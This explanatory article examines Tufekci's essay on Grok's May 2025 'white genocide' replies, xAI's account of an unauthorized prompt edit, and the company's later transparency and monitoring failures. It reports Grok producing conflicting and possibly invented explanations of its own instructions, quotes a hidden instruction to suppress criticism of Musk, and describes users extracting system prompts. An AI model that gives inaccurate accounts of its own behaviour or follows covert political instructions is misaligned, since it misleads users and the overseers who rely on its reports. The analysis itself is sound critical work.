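# Zeynep Tufekci's New York Times essay on Grok and "white genocide" (May 2025)

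## What Grok said on 14 May 2025 and how its instructions work

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, television or their pets. The answers appeared publicly on the social network X and stopped within hours. Zeynep Tufekci, a Turkish-American sociologist who holds a chair at Princeton and writes opinion pieces for The New York Times, published an essay about the episode there on 17 May. *Grok Goes Bonkers Part 1* (Simanaitis Says, 2025) gives its headline as "For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk's Chatbot Lost Its Mind". Tufekci argued that either someone had secretly changed the chatbot's instructions or Grok had invented a convincing story about itself.

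Grok runs on a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. xAI, which Musk founded and which wrote Grok's instructions, first released it in November 2023. Musk had pitched Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to rival chatbots, whose output he called "woke". He also controlled X, formerly Twitter, the network that carried Grok's answers. VentureBeat noted in its report on 14 May 2025 that X was by then a subsidiary of xAI. SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

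The incident involved the @grok bot, which since 7 March 2025 has replied on X when a user tags it under a post. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with the bot from its first twelve weeks, which include 14 May. About four in five prompts were replies in existing threads. Requests for information made up 36.6% of the total and requests to verify a claim another 17.8%, often just "Is this true?" *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a competing bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People were using Grok to judge claims, though 76.8% of the users in the first sample tried it only once and most replies reached few readers.

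### The claim about South Africa

"White genocide" is the belief that somebody is deliberately exterminating white people. In the South African version, the supposed victims are white farmers, most of them Afrikaners, the white minority that dominated politics under apartheid. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, call the allegations unfounded and liken them to the Great Replacement theory, the belief in a similar plot carried out through immigration.

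Attacks on South African farms do happen, and some are very brutal, but there is no evidence of a racial plot behind them. Of the 225 people killed on farms between April 2020 and March 2024, 101 were farm workers, most of them Black. The total is about 56 deaths a year, in a country with roughly 26,000 murders a year. Nolan and Smith cite police data in which farm attacks affect all racial groups and the usual motive is theft. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil-rights organisation, which found that white South Africans were underrepresented among murder victims. A South African court concluded in February 2025 that the claims of a white genocide were not true, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025). The Institute for Security Studies, a research body in Pretoria, has called the idea "completely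 false".

Many of Grok's replies also mentioned "Kill the Boer", a song from the struggle against apartheid. "Boer" means a white farmer. South African courts had treated the song as hate speech in some contexts, but a 2022 ruling treated it as protected political expression.

Musk, who was born in Pretoria, had claimed for years that white South Africans were threatened with genocide. "They are openly pushing for genocide of white people in South Africa," he wrote on X in July 2023. On 24 March 2025 he complained that the "legacy media" never mentioned it. When a user asked Grok about that post, the bot answered that no trustworthy source supported him, according to Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’*.

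By May the subject had also become part of US policy. President Trump, whom Musk was then advising, had suspended most refugee admissions in January and then made an exception for Afrikaners. The first 59 white South Africans landed near Washington on 12 May. Trump said they were escaping a genocide, but the South African government denied there was one.

### 13 to 17 May

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that on Tuesday 13 May Musk reposted a video of a South African road lined with white crosses, adding the words "So many crosses". The account that had posted the video wrote that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses honoured victims "of all races, not just white farmers as claimed". It compared 806 farm murders over more than thirteen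 years with a national total of over 19,000 murders in 2019.

Grok seems to have misidentified the crosses as the Witkruis Monument. Journalists later traced the footage to a protest display in KwaZulu-Natal that stood for less than 48 hours in 2020, after robbers murdered a farming couple. Grok was right on the point in dispute, since the farmer who put up the crosses says they stood for farmers of all races.

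The off-topic replies became noticeable the next day, Wednesday 14 May. Aric Toler, a visual investigations journalist at The New York Times, was among the first to point them out. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, asked Grok "is this true?" about a photograph from the Westminster dog show, and its answer began "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial". According to The Daily Beast, NBC News found more than 20 such replies to unrelated questions. Axios also mentions screenshots from "the past few days" that it could not verify, so there may have been isolated cases earlier.

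404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* reports that the episode ended a few hours after it began. xAI later said the change that caused it was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time (6:15 a.m. in New York), and X had deleted many of the replies by 6:45 p.m. New York time. If xAI's time is right, the episode lasted at most about half a day. While it was happening, Tufekci got Grok to produce what purported to be the new wording of its instructions and posted the result.

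xAI and X left reporters' questions unanswered through most of Thursday 15 May. The company's statement came out that night, Pacific time: Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp that corresponds to 9:50 p.m. in California. It blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt. Tufekci's essay followed on Saturday 17 May.

Musk's post about the crosses, Grok's correction and the malfunction all fell within about two days. The malfunction may have been a response to the correction, but the only public evidence for this is the order of events. Gizmodo suggested that someone wanted to bring the bot into line with its owner, but conceded that it had no proof.

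### The replies

A user asked Grok to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok did so ("Drop your weapons, avoid Tilted Towers chaos"), then turned to attacks on white farmers, adding that courts "dismiss 'white genocide' as a myth" and that "the truth is murky". Another user asked how many times the television channel HBO had changed its name. Grok gave the number, then a paragraph on South Africa that ended in scepticism "of both narratives". TechCentral printed a reply that compared switching enterprise software to swapping a Lego castle for wooden blocks, and a few sentences later said Grok was "unsure about the South Africa claims, as evidence is conflicting". When Gizmodo's reporter asked "is this true?" under a comedy writer's picture of a puppy, Grok's reply included the line "exaggerated claims lack solid proof".

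Of the half-dozen Grok replies that reporters printed at any length, only one clearly leans towards the conspiracy theory. A user had posted a photograph of a grassy landscape and asked where it was. Grok could not identify the location and went on to say that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted", though it also disowned "exaggerated claims".

Thompson (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*, quotes an even stranger reply about the politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr. It states, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real", and the next sentence opens with "Yet". The user who had asked about Musk's March post came back that same Wednesday to ask whether anything had changed, and Grok again answered that no credible evidence supported the claim.

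Whatever changed that day made Grok bring up the topic much more reliably than it made Grok give an opinion on it. The sample is poor, since reporters picked the striking cases and X removed most of the rest. Grok's hedging would still have misled a reader who knew nothing of the matter into thinking that a claim a court had rejected three months earlier was an open question. It is hard to say how much of that hedging was new, since Grok's sober correction about the crosses the day before also contained the sentence "Racial motivations are debated".

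### How an answer comes together

A language model generates a reply one word or word fragment at a time, rather than looking up a finished answer. It takes in text, estimates what is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the reply is complete. The reply depends on the text the model takes in and on its weights, the many numbers fixed during training.

The model's weights stay the same from one user to the next, but xAI's software assembles a new input text each time somebody tags the bot. The text begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator writes and the user normally doesn't see. The software then adds posts from the conversation, search results and the user's own message. The model processes all of this as one long text to continue.

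Most of a system prompt consists of routine instructions. The version for the @grok bot that xAI published on the night of its statement includes rules to answer in the language of the question, stay within 750 characters and leave out formatting marks. Other lines set the bot's attitude. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes one of them: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Another line instructs the bot to express uncertainty when it is unsure.

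The baseball reply that 404 Media printed was to a baseball podcast's account, which had asked @grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, shortstop of the Baltimore Orioles. Grok's first sentence put his 2025 WAR (wins above replacement, an estimate of how many extra wins a player is worth to the team) at approximately 6.5. Grok gave the figure because the user had asked for statistics, and its training made the sentence fluent. The figure is almost certainly wrong, because the season was seven weeks old and 6.5 is what an excellent player accumulates over a whole season. Language models often produce plausible false statements like this, usually called fabrications or hallucinations, even without political instructions.

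The second sentence begins "Regarding the South African context", though there was no such context in the podcast. The phrase is easiest to understand if the model's input did contain one, in a part that the user had not written. Other replies change subject in a similar way. The one about Kennedy does so with "On the South Africa topic", and the one about the landscape refers to a "broader topic implied". Grok then discussed "Kill the Boer", the courts and the crime data, and concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence of genocide per mainstream analyses".

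That doubtful ending may also come from the prompt. If the lines about scepticism and uncertainty were already in force on Wednesday, which is likely but not certain, the model had one instruction pushing it towards a contested claim and others telling it to doubt. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with other instructions from the platform or the user.

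The software includes the same system prompt in every request, so a person who edits it immediately changes the basis of every reply, on all subjects and in all languages, and can reverse the edit just as fast. xAI lists separate prompts for the @grok bot and its ordinary chat assistant, so an edit to one does not necessarily affect the other. A prompt also does not determine the exact wording of a reply, because the model selects among likely continuations partly by chance. This may be why Gizmodo got a normal answer when it asked about a well-known joke post on the price of candles.

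Changing the weights takes longer, because it means assembling examples of the wanted behaviour, training the model further on them and checking what else has changed. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that if a model kept telling people to eat a stone a day, correcting that one falsehood would be "pretty time-consuming and technically difficult". A more targeted method is to adjust a specific pattern inside the model. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic found the pattern in its model Claude that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it, after which Claude brought up the bridge in answers about almost anything. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes this method as far more involved than editing a prompt.

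Riedl, Guzdial and Golbeck were all inferring the cause from outside xAI. Riedl did not rule out a botched round of extra training, or even a deliberate version of the bridge experiment. Guzdial thought the prompt was a much more likely cause, because a careful change to the weights would have affected only answers to relevant questions, whereas "white genocide" came up in exchanges about shortstops and puppies. Golbeck reached a similar view from the wording. She told Newsday (2025) that chatbot output normally varies, but these replies kept making nearly identical points.

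## Tufekci's argument: a changed prompt or an invented one

Tufekci (2025), in *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk’s Chatbot Lost Its Mind*, begins with Musk's post about the crosses. She writes that the accusation of genocide is either a moral stain or "shameless alarmist disinformation, depending on whom you ask". On Tuesday, Grok largely rejected the accusation. Tufekci tries to work out why the bot was bringing it up unasked a day later, but leaves the question open.

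Tufekci's argument rests on how little anyone can see inside large language models. Even a model's makers cannot follow how it arrives at an answer, and the system prompt steers it only imperfectly. People who wanted to know why Grok kept talking about South Africa had few ways to find out, and many asked Grok itself.

One of Grok's replies described "white genocide" as something "I'm instructed to accept as real". Tufekci asked for the exact wording of the instruction, and Grok produced a paragraph that it presented as the "verbatim" text from its system prompt. Tufekci points out that Grok may have made the paragraph up.

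Tufekci finds both possibilities alarming. If someone at xAI secretly changed the prompt, the episode shows the danger of concentrated power, since a single engineer could affect what millions of people believe. If Grok invented the instruction, the episode shows how easily a chatbot can fool us. Her third worry is that Grok kept doubting the claim, though Musk may well have wanted it to do otherwise. This is funny, but it also means that the owner of a powerful system could not fully control it. A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI update had unexpectedly made ChatGPT absurdly flattering. The essay ends by warning that chatbots are not our friends.

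Tufekci never says in the essay that Musk ordered the change. Her point about concentrated power is conditional, and her example is an engineer. Other writers went further. Gizmodo guessed that Musk had done it himself, and Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, called Grok's statements "the closest we'll get to a smoking gun", though he added that Grok might be telling people what they wanted to hear.

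By choosing an engineer as her example, Tufekci makes the argument stronger, because it holds no matter who made the edit. It holds even on xAI's own account, which the essay mentions with some irony. Tufekci does not discuss the fixes that the company promised, including a rule that nobody can change the prompt without a colleague's review. That rule would take this power away from a single engineer, but not from whoever runs the company.

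The danger extends beyond Grok. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, notes that several parties can change a prompt at any time without users seeing the change or its effects. Users may then attribute the operator's choice to the model's character.

Tufekci's "millions" needs qualifying. Most of the bot's answers are deep inside conversation threads, and Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok may work more as a private resource than as a public intervention. The altered prompt was also live for half a day at most, and its effects were too absurd to persuade many people. They may have done more to make people distrust the bot. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's Grok AI is spamming X users* quotes a member of a Grok community on Discord who complained that one could no longer tell whether an answer was true "or pushed by Elon".

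The two cases in the essay can also both be true, since somebody may have changed the prompt and Grok may still have got the wording wrong when Tufekci asked for it. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, took roughly this view. According to Landymore, Fraser did not believe Grok had quoted the prompt verbatim but thought it had pieced together a fair description of what "basically happened".

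### The recited instruction

Defector's *Elon Musk’s Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* reprints the whole paragraph, which has four sentences. The first tells Grok, "when responding to queries", to accept the narrative of white genocide as real and to treat farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated. The second tells it to acknowledge the issue's complexity but to include this perspective in its responses, "even if the query is unrelated". The third calls for more primary data and scepticism towards "mainstream narratives that dismiss these claims". The last forbids support for violence or genocide.

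Tufekci blames the off-topic replies on the first four words, "When responding to queries." Presumably she means that whoever wrote them had queries about South Africa in mind, but Grok applied the instruction to every query. However, the next sentence of the same paragraph says explicitly that the perspective belongs in answers to unrelated questions. If the paragraph is genuine, Grok followed its instructions, at least as far as the subject was concerned.

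That changes the lesson somewhat. The writer Max Read, whom Platformer quotes, thought the episode would encourage "a political, rather than a mystical, understanding" of AI. He argued that an AI whose makers know how to control it deserves the same suspicion that people already know how to apply to a newspaper or a cable channel. Tufekci's first case allows for this view, but her essay's emphasis on opaque machinery weighs against it. Grok's replies partly support both views, since the change largely determined what Grok talked about but mostly not what it concluded.

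The phrase about unrelated queries best explains the behaviour, but it also looks the most like an explanation made up afterwards, which is another reason to suspect it. Someone who wanted to spread the claim would hardly ask for it in answers about baseball, unless they were very careless. But a language model that has to explain why it keeps bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations could easily come up with an instruction to do so.

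### How far to trust the wording

The prompts a chatbot recites are often close to the real ones, since the model can copy from the text it is processing. The programmer Simon Willison observed in July 2025 that Grok 4, a newer version, "will happily repeat its system prompt". *Just Ask* (2026) compared a prompt extracted from a later Grok with the official one and scored their similarity in meaning at 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. In February 2025, xAI confirmed a prompt change that users had reported, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

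Some of Grok's statements on 14 May are stronger evidence of an instruction somewhere in the model's input than the paragraph Tufekci obtained, because nobody had asked for them and a leading question therefore cannot explain them. One example is the reply about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. that Thompson quotes. Another is the reply to the question "Are we fucked?", which contains the words "I'm instructed to accept as real". With a line about "a failure to address this genocide", it goes further towards the conspiracy theory than nearly all the other replies that journalists preserved, before returning to the usual scepticism.

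The sentence in that reply continues "based on provided facts", which suggests that the input contained background material as well as an order. Fraser's theory would account for this. He supposed that a separate model, with access to web and X search, had received the instruction and was writing a "Post Analysis" that xAI's software then inserted into Grok's input. In that case, Grok's own system prompt would not have contained an instruction for it to recite. The prompt that xAI later published for the bot mentions a "response above" and tells Grok to treat its results as a first-pass internet search, so the bot did get material from some earlier step. But Fraser's evidence for the Post Analysis consisted largely of Grok's own references to it, which raises the same problem.

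The best support for a changed prompt comes from people who did not rely on Grok's own explanation. The two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media pointed to the system prompt based on the bot's behaviour, and xAI then confirmed that someone had modified it. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints the full statement, in which xAI says the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement does not name the topic, quote the instruction or mention unrelated questions.

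The paragraph Grok recited to Tufekci calls for a point of view, which is not quite the "specific response" that xAI's statement describes. xAI's phrase does fit some of Grok's replies well. Aric Toler posted four screenshots with variations of the same passage, and the version that VentureBeat reprints begins "The focus on white genocide in South Africa stems from concerns about farm attacks", as if a user had asked Grok to explain the focus. xAI may only have been choosing vague words, and its statement is compatible with Tufekci's paragraph and with many other instructions.

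Platformer was about right when it wrote that xAI had "essentially confirmed the leading theory" of a changed prompt, but warned readers not to trust the text that Grok had given Tufekci. Defector argued that only people inside X or xAI could confirm the wording, and added that Musk could not deny it without admitting that Grok makes things up. In its statement, xAI neither denied the wording nor admitted that Grok makes things up.

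The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) still repeated some of the wording. It said Grok had "reportedly received instructions" to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives", a phrase from the third sentence of the recited paragraph, and suggested that these instructions might explain why Grok had also cast doubt on established facts about the Holocaust. Within about a week, a text that Grok may have invented had become part of the explanation for a different malfunction. This is close to what Tufekci feared in the second case, although The Decoder hedged.

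### Grok's conflicting explanations

Other users got similar statements out of Grok, but these are weak corroboration. On 14 May it told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address white genocide as "real and racially motivated". VentureBeat printed this answer together with Grok's references. Grok's suggestion that Musk may have influenced the instruction was based on a post another X user had written that day. Grok also cited an Indian Express item for its statement that users were noticing the off-topic replies, but that item was dated 25 March, seven weeks before the episode.

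Grok was therefore repeating what people on X said about it as an explanation of its own behavior. Users who posted screenshots of these answers gave it more material for later ones, so multiple such answers are not independent evidence. Landymore also could not verify that all the screenshots were authentic.

Explanations from after the episode are even less reliable. A language model has no access to the previous day's prompt, so once xAI had removed the instruction, Grok could no longer copy it and could only draw on posts, news reports and plausible guesses. Its most elaborate explanation seems to date from this stage. Grok told Nolan and Smith that xAI had "explicitly directed" it to accept the narrative and that the instruction "overrode my usual process of focusing on relevance and verified information". It added that it had since "been adjusted", and that many of the offending replies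 were gone. The information about the deletions could only have come from outside sources, and the information about the instruction may have too.

Grok's explanations also kept changing. In a CNN report carried by Madison365, Grok attributed the replies to its own "failure to pivot away from the incorrect topic once I introduced it". Another answer denied that xAI had given any such instruction and blamed an over-weighted subset of the training data. After xAI's statement, Grok blamed "some rogue employee at xAI", according to VentureBeat. When Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone asked whether the employee was Musk, Grok answered that it doubted this, since the boss would not need to "sneak around like some intern". Anybody could have made that argument, so it is not evidence of who made the change.

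xAI later acknowledged a weakness of this kind. In July 2025 it explained that Grok 4, when a user asked for its surname, had searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about itself. Willison (2025) quotes the rule that the company then added to the prompt: on questions about Grok's own identity or behaviour, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". This was a newer model than the one Tufekci questioned, but the @grok bot of May was already citing posts on X as evidence about itself.

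Tufekci's paragraph probably gets the gist right, because Grok's unprompted replies and xAI's admission both support it. But there is no good reason to quote the paragraph as the text someone at xAI typed.

### The essay of July 2025

After Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in July, Tufekci returned to the subject in The New York Times. In *Musk’s chatbot started spouting Nazi propaganda. That’s not the scariest part*, Tufekci (2025) calls language models "plausibility engines", whose output can be plausible without being true. Their training data includes some of the vilest material on the internet. She describes system prompts as "just guidelines", which let companies nudge a model but not control it.

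In July, Tufekci covered the May episode in two sentences, writing that a new system prompt got Grok to rant about a "nonexistent" genocide and that xAI fixed the prompt, "which it said had not been authorized". She is much less cautious than before. She no longer treats the existence of a genocide as depending on whom you ask, and she states the changed prompt as fact, which is fair after xAI's admission. She doesn't mention the paragraph Grok recited. In May she had offered invention as one of two possible explanations for that paragraph, but by July she was describing everything a chatbot writes as plausible output that may or may not be true.

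The July essay also puts less emphasis on concentrated power. Tufekci still describes Musk as the "philosopher-king" of his companies, but she insists that the trouble is not confined to Grok. Google had instructed its Gemini model not to show too many white men, and Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and female popes. After researchers gave an OpenAI model a little extra training on something unrelated, it produced praise for Hitler and vows to enslave humanity. Neither case involves an owner secretly pushing a political claim, so they support the point about poor control much better than the May episode did. Tufekci also gives a reason for her earlier warning about friendship. Companies design chatbots to be liked, and the bots flatter users to keep them engaged. Some users have reportedly spiralled into delusion.

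"Nudged, not controlled" only partly describes the May episode, because the changed prompt did control what Grok talked about. The label "plausibility engines" explains why nobody should have believed the recited paragraph on Grok's word alone, but it doesn't settle whether Grok invented the paragraph. A model with its prompt in context can often repeat it quite accurately, as the later extractions show.

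Tufekci was also quicker to name a cause in July. xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "and so we got MechaHitler". The company said that after a code update Grok had relied too heavily on X users' posts. In May, Grok itself had given Tufekci a more convenient explanation, and she questioned whether it was true.

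## xAI's explanation and whether its fixes held

xAI published its account on X on the evening of 15 May. According to the company, someone had altered the @grok bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. the previous day to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The alteration broke the company's internal policies and bypassed its code review, the step at which a colleague checks a change before it goes live. xAI had investigated the change and, according to Bloomberg Law, reversed it.

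This account has considerable support. It matches what outside computer scientists had already worked out from the bot's behaviour. xAI admitted that its own safeguard had failed, rather than blaming its users or the unpredictability of language models, and it published the bot's prompt the same night. A company that wanted to insert a political message into its product would be unlikely to call the attempt a violation of its "core values" and then invite the public to inspect later changes to the prompt.

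xAI made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and which keeps a dated record of every edit, so that the public could review each change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

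xAI did not say who had made the change, why, or whether anybody had asked for it. It did not publish the instruction either, so the only version in circulation is the paragraph Grok recited to Tufekci. VentureBeat noted that the company also left out how the edit had got past its approval process, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it was silent on any consequences for the staff involved. As Gizmodo noticed, xAI did not even say that an employee was responsible. The word "employees" comes up only in the promise about future edits. When Newsday reported that an employee had made the change, that was an inference, though a natural one.

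Gizmodo suspected Musk. The time of the edit does not rule him out, because he was travelling in the Gulf with Trump and it was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar. Nor does xAI's description of the edit as "unauthorized", because an edit that skips review breaks the rules no matter who makes it, unless the rules exempt the owner. xAI did not say whether they do.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed far more about a failure of its own. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update in late April made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. It launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. It had no specific test for sycophancy,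 and the users in its trial liked the new version. OpenAI now described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, compared OpenAI's explanation to a good post-mortem of a service outage, though he had found its first attempt "relatively thin". xAI had some reason to say less, since it was describing misconduct by a particular person and OpenAI was admitting a collective misjudgement, but that was a reason to withhold the person's name, not the text of the instruction.

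### The February precedent

xAI had offered a similar explanation three months before. In February 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 3, users asked the chatbot who spread the most disinformation on X. Grok could display the reasoning behind an answer, and there they found the instruction "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". It did not work very well. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) describes, Grok revealed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender".

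Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that "Elon was not involved at any point". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports that he also wished the employee had talked to him first. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. When Euronews checked, Grok was again naming Musk without hedging.

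Babuschkin wrote that the system was working as it should because xAI did not hide its prompts from users who asked for them. Users did catch the instruction within days of Grok 3's release. But by then a single employee had already changed what Grok was supposed to tell the public about the company's owner, which is the power Tufekci worried about in May.

In May xAI said that someone had "circumvented" an existing review process. Either the company had introduced this process after February, or it had one all along that an engineer could ignore. One of the two unauthorized changes protected Musk's reputation, and the other promoted a claim he had been making for years. Two employees may each have wanted to please Musk, or he may have requested the changes, but outsiders cannot tell which from xAI's statements.

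### The Holocaust replies

On Thursday 15 May, the day after the South Africa replies, a user asked Grok how many Jews died in the Holocaust. Grok attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream sources" and said it was sceptical because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also condemned the genocide. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reported that the next day Grok told another user its scepticism was due to "an unauthorized change to my programming" on 14 May. The Independent reported that by Sunday Grok was again giving the six million figure and citing "extensive historical evidence".

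It is doubtful whether xAI itself ever attributed the Holocaust reply to the earlier change. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it did. The Decoder, however, wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were linked. Mediaite quotes only the chatbot, whose explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable.

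The dates also fit xAI's explanation poorly. The South Africa replies had stopped on Wednesday, so the altered prompt was presumably gone when the user asked about the Holocaust on Thursday. The prompt that xAI published that night included lines about scepticism, which could have produced the reply on their own. A slow or incomplete rollback is also possible. But if the published lines caused the reply, Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust because of text that xAI endorsed.

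### July 2025 and the published prompts

xAI kept its first promise at once, and outsiders soon made use of it. The company added the line about politically incorrect claims to the public instructions over the 4 July weekend, as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When Grok praised Hitler on 8 July, anyone could look up the latest edits and form a theory. Willison's best guess two days later was that this line and another, about biased media, were the root of the problem. In February, users had had to get the text out of the chatbot.

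xAI then gave a different cause. In its post-mortem, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, the company blamed an update to "upstream" code, meaning software that does its work before the bot writes a reply. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and brought back a set of old instructions. One of them told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text does not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts.

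The files on GitHub are templates, and xAI's software adds text to them before sending them to the model. Even an accurate, up-to-date file can lack the sentence that causes a problem. The published files might also fail to show a repeat of the May incident, especially if Colin Fraser was right that the instruction about South Africa reached Grok through an earlier processing step. Willison noted that xAI was updating the repository by hand and urged it to publish new prompts automatically.

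The prompt may not be the most important part of the explanation. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small prompt change cannot make other companies' models produce Nazi content. On that view, xAI's model already had weak safeguards, and publishing the prompt would not have revealed this.

xAI responded to the July failure by publishing more. It promised to put the bot's new prompt on GitHub, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). By 15 July it had also posted corrections to the prompts of Grok 4, which had been looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. One new line told the model to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison could match each edit to the fault it was supposed to correct, and he noticed when xAI later added three words to one of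 them. This is how the company had said publication would work.

In November 2025 xAI was still more open about its system prompts than most of its competitors. *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of eight AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, credits xAI with publishing prompts for several products, including the @grok bot. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems, and only Anthropic did something similar. Regulators had also begun to want system prompts, and the European Union's code of practice for AI asks its signatories to include them in a report on each model.

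After that the updates seem to have stopped. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which tracks the repository, dated the last edit to six months earlier and listed the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive". xAI may have left its prompts unchanged for that half year, but that would be surprising while regulators were investigating Grok. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. He may have forgotten xAI's repository or stopped counting it.

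xAI did publish other prompts later. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, its programming tool, could upload entire directories of their files to the company's storage. xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's whole code, prompts included. Willison (2026) presumed that it wanted to regain users' trust, and regretted that the release contained only the current version and no history. As in May 2025, the company had opened its files after a scandal.

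### Review and monitoring

Outsiders can't easily verify the second promise because xAI did not specify the new checks. The July failure does not show that the company broke it. xAI blamed a code update and did not call it unauthorized, so the company may have followed its rule about prompt edits while the update restored old instructions another way. If anyone reviewed the update, they did not notice that it would restore those instructions.

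It is also unclear whether Musk is bound by xAI's promise that no employee could change the system prompt alone. On 12 July 2025, two months after that promise, he wrote that he had spent "several hours" trying to fix Grok's politics with the system prompt, but that the real problem lay in the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He may only have tried out drafts that colleagues reviewed before they went live.

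A review does little good if the reviewers cannot safely object. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Kim says he was fired in September 2025, before a safety presentation he was due to give to the company's leadership. These are one side's allegations, and they concern safety in general more than prompt edits.

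The public can judge the monitoring promise more easily because its failures are visible. Eight weeks after xAI announced its round-the-clock team, the faulty July update ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", which should have been easy to notice, and the update had gone live late in the evening in California, when a night shift should have been useful.

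The response to the next big scandal was even slower. From late December 2025, many users got Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexual images, which it posted on X. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3 million such images in eight days, including about 23,000 of children. Almost 30% of the images of children that researchers found were still on X at least a week after someone flagged them. X first responded officially after nearly a week of backlash, and it blamed the users, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

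The published prompts did help journalists in this case. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* found that xAI's safety rules on GitHub prohibited sexual material involving children but also instructed Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. The rules were two months old by then, and xAI had not changed them in response to the scandal.

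Oregon and Virginia, which sued in November 2026, allege that the company removed safeguards on purpose because sexual content would attract users. New Mexico, which sued on 1 December, alleges that the company ignored warnings from its own staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If the states are right, even a monitoring team that reported the images within minutes would not have helped, because the people in charge wanted the feature. Offensive text also remained a problem. X was investigating racist posts by Grok in March 2026, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts*, and the bot's replies caused another scandal in August.

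### DiResta's three demands

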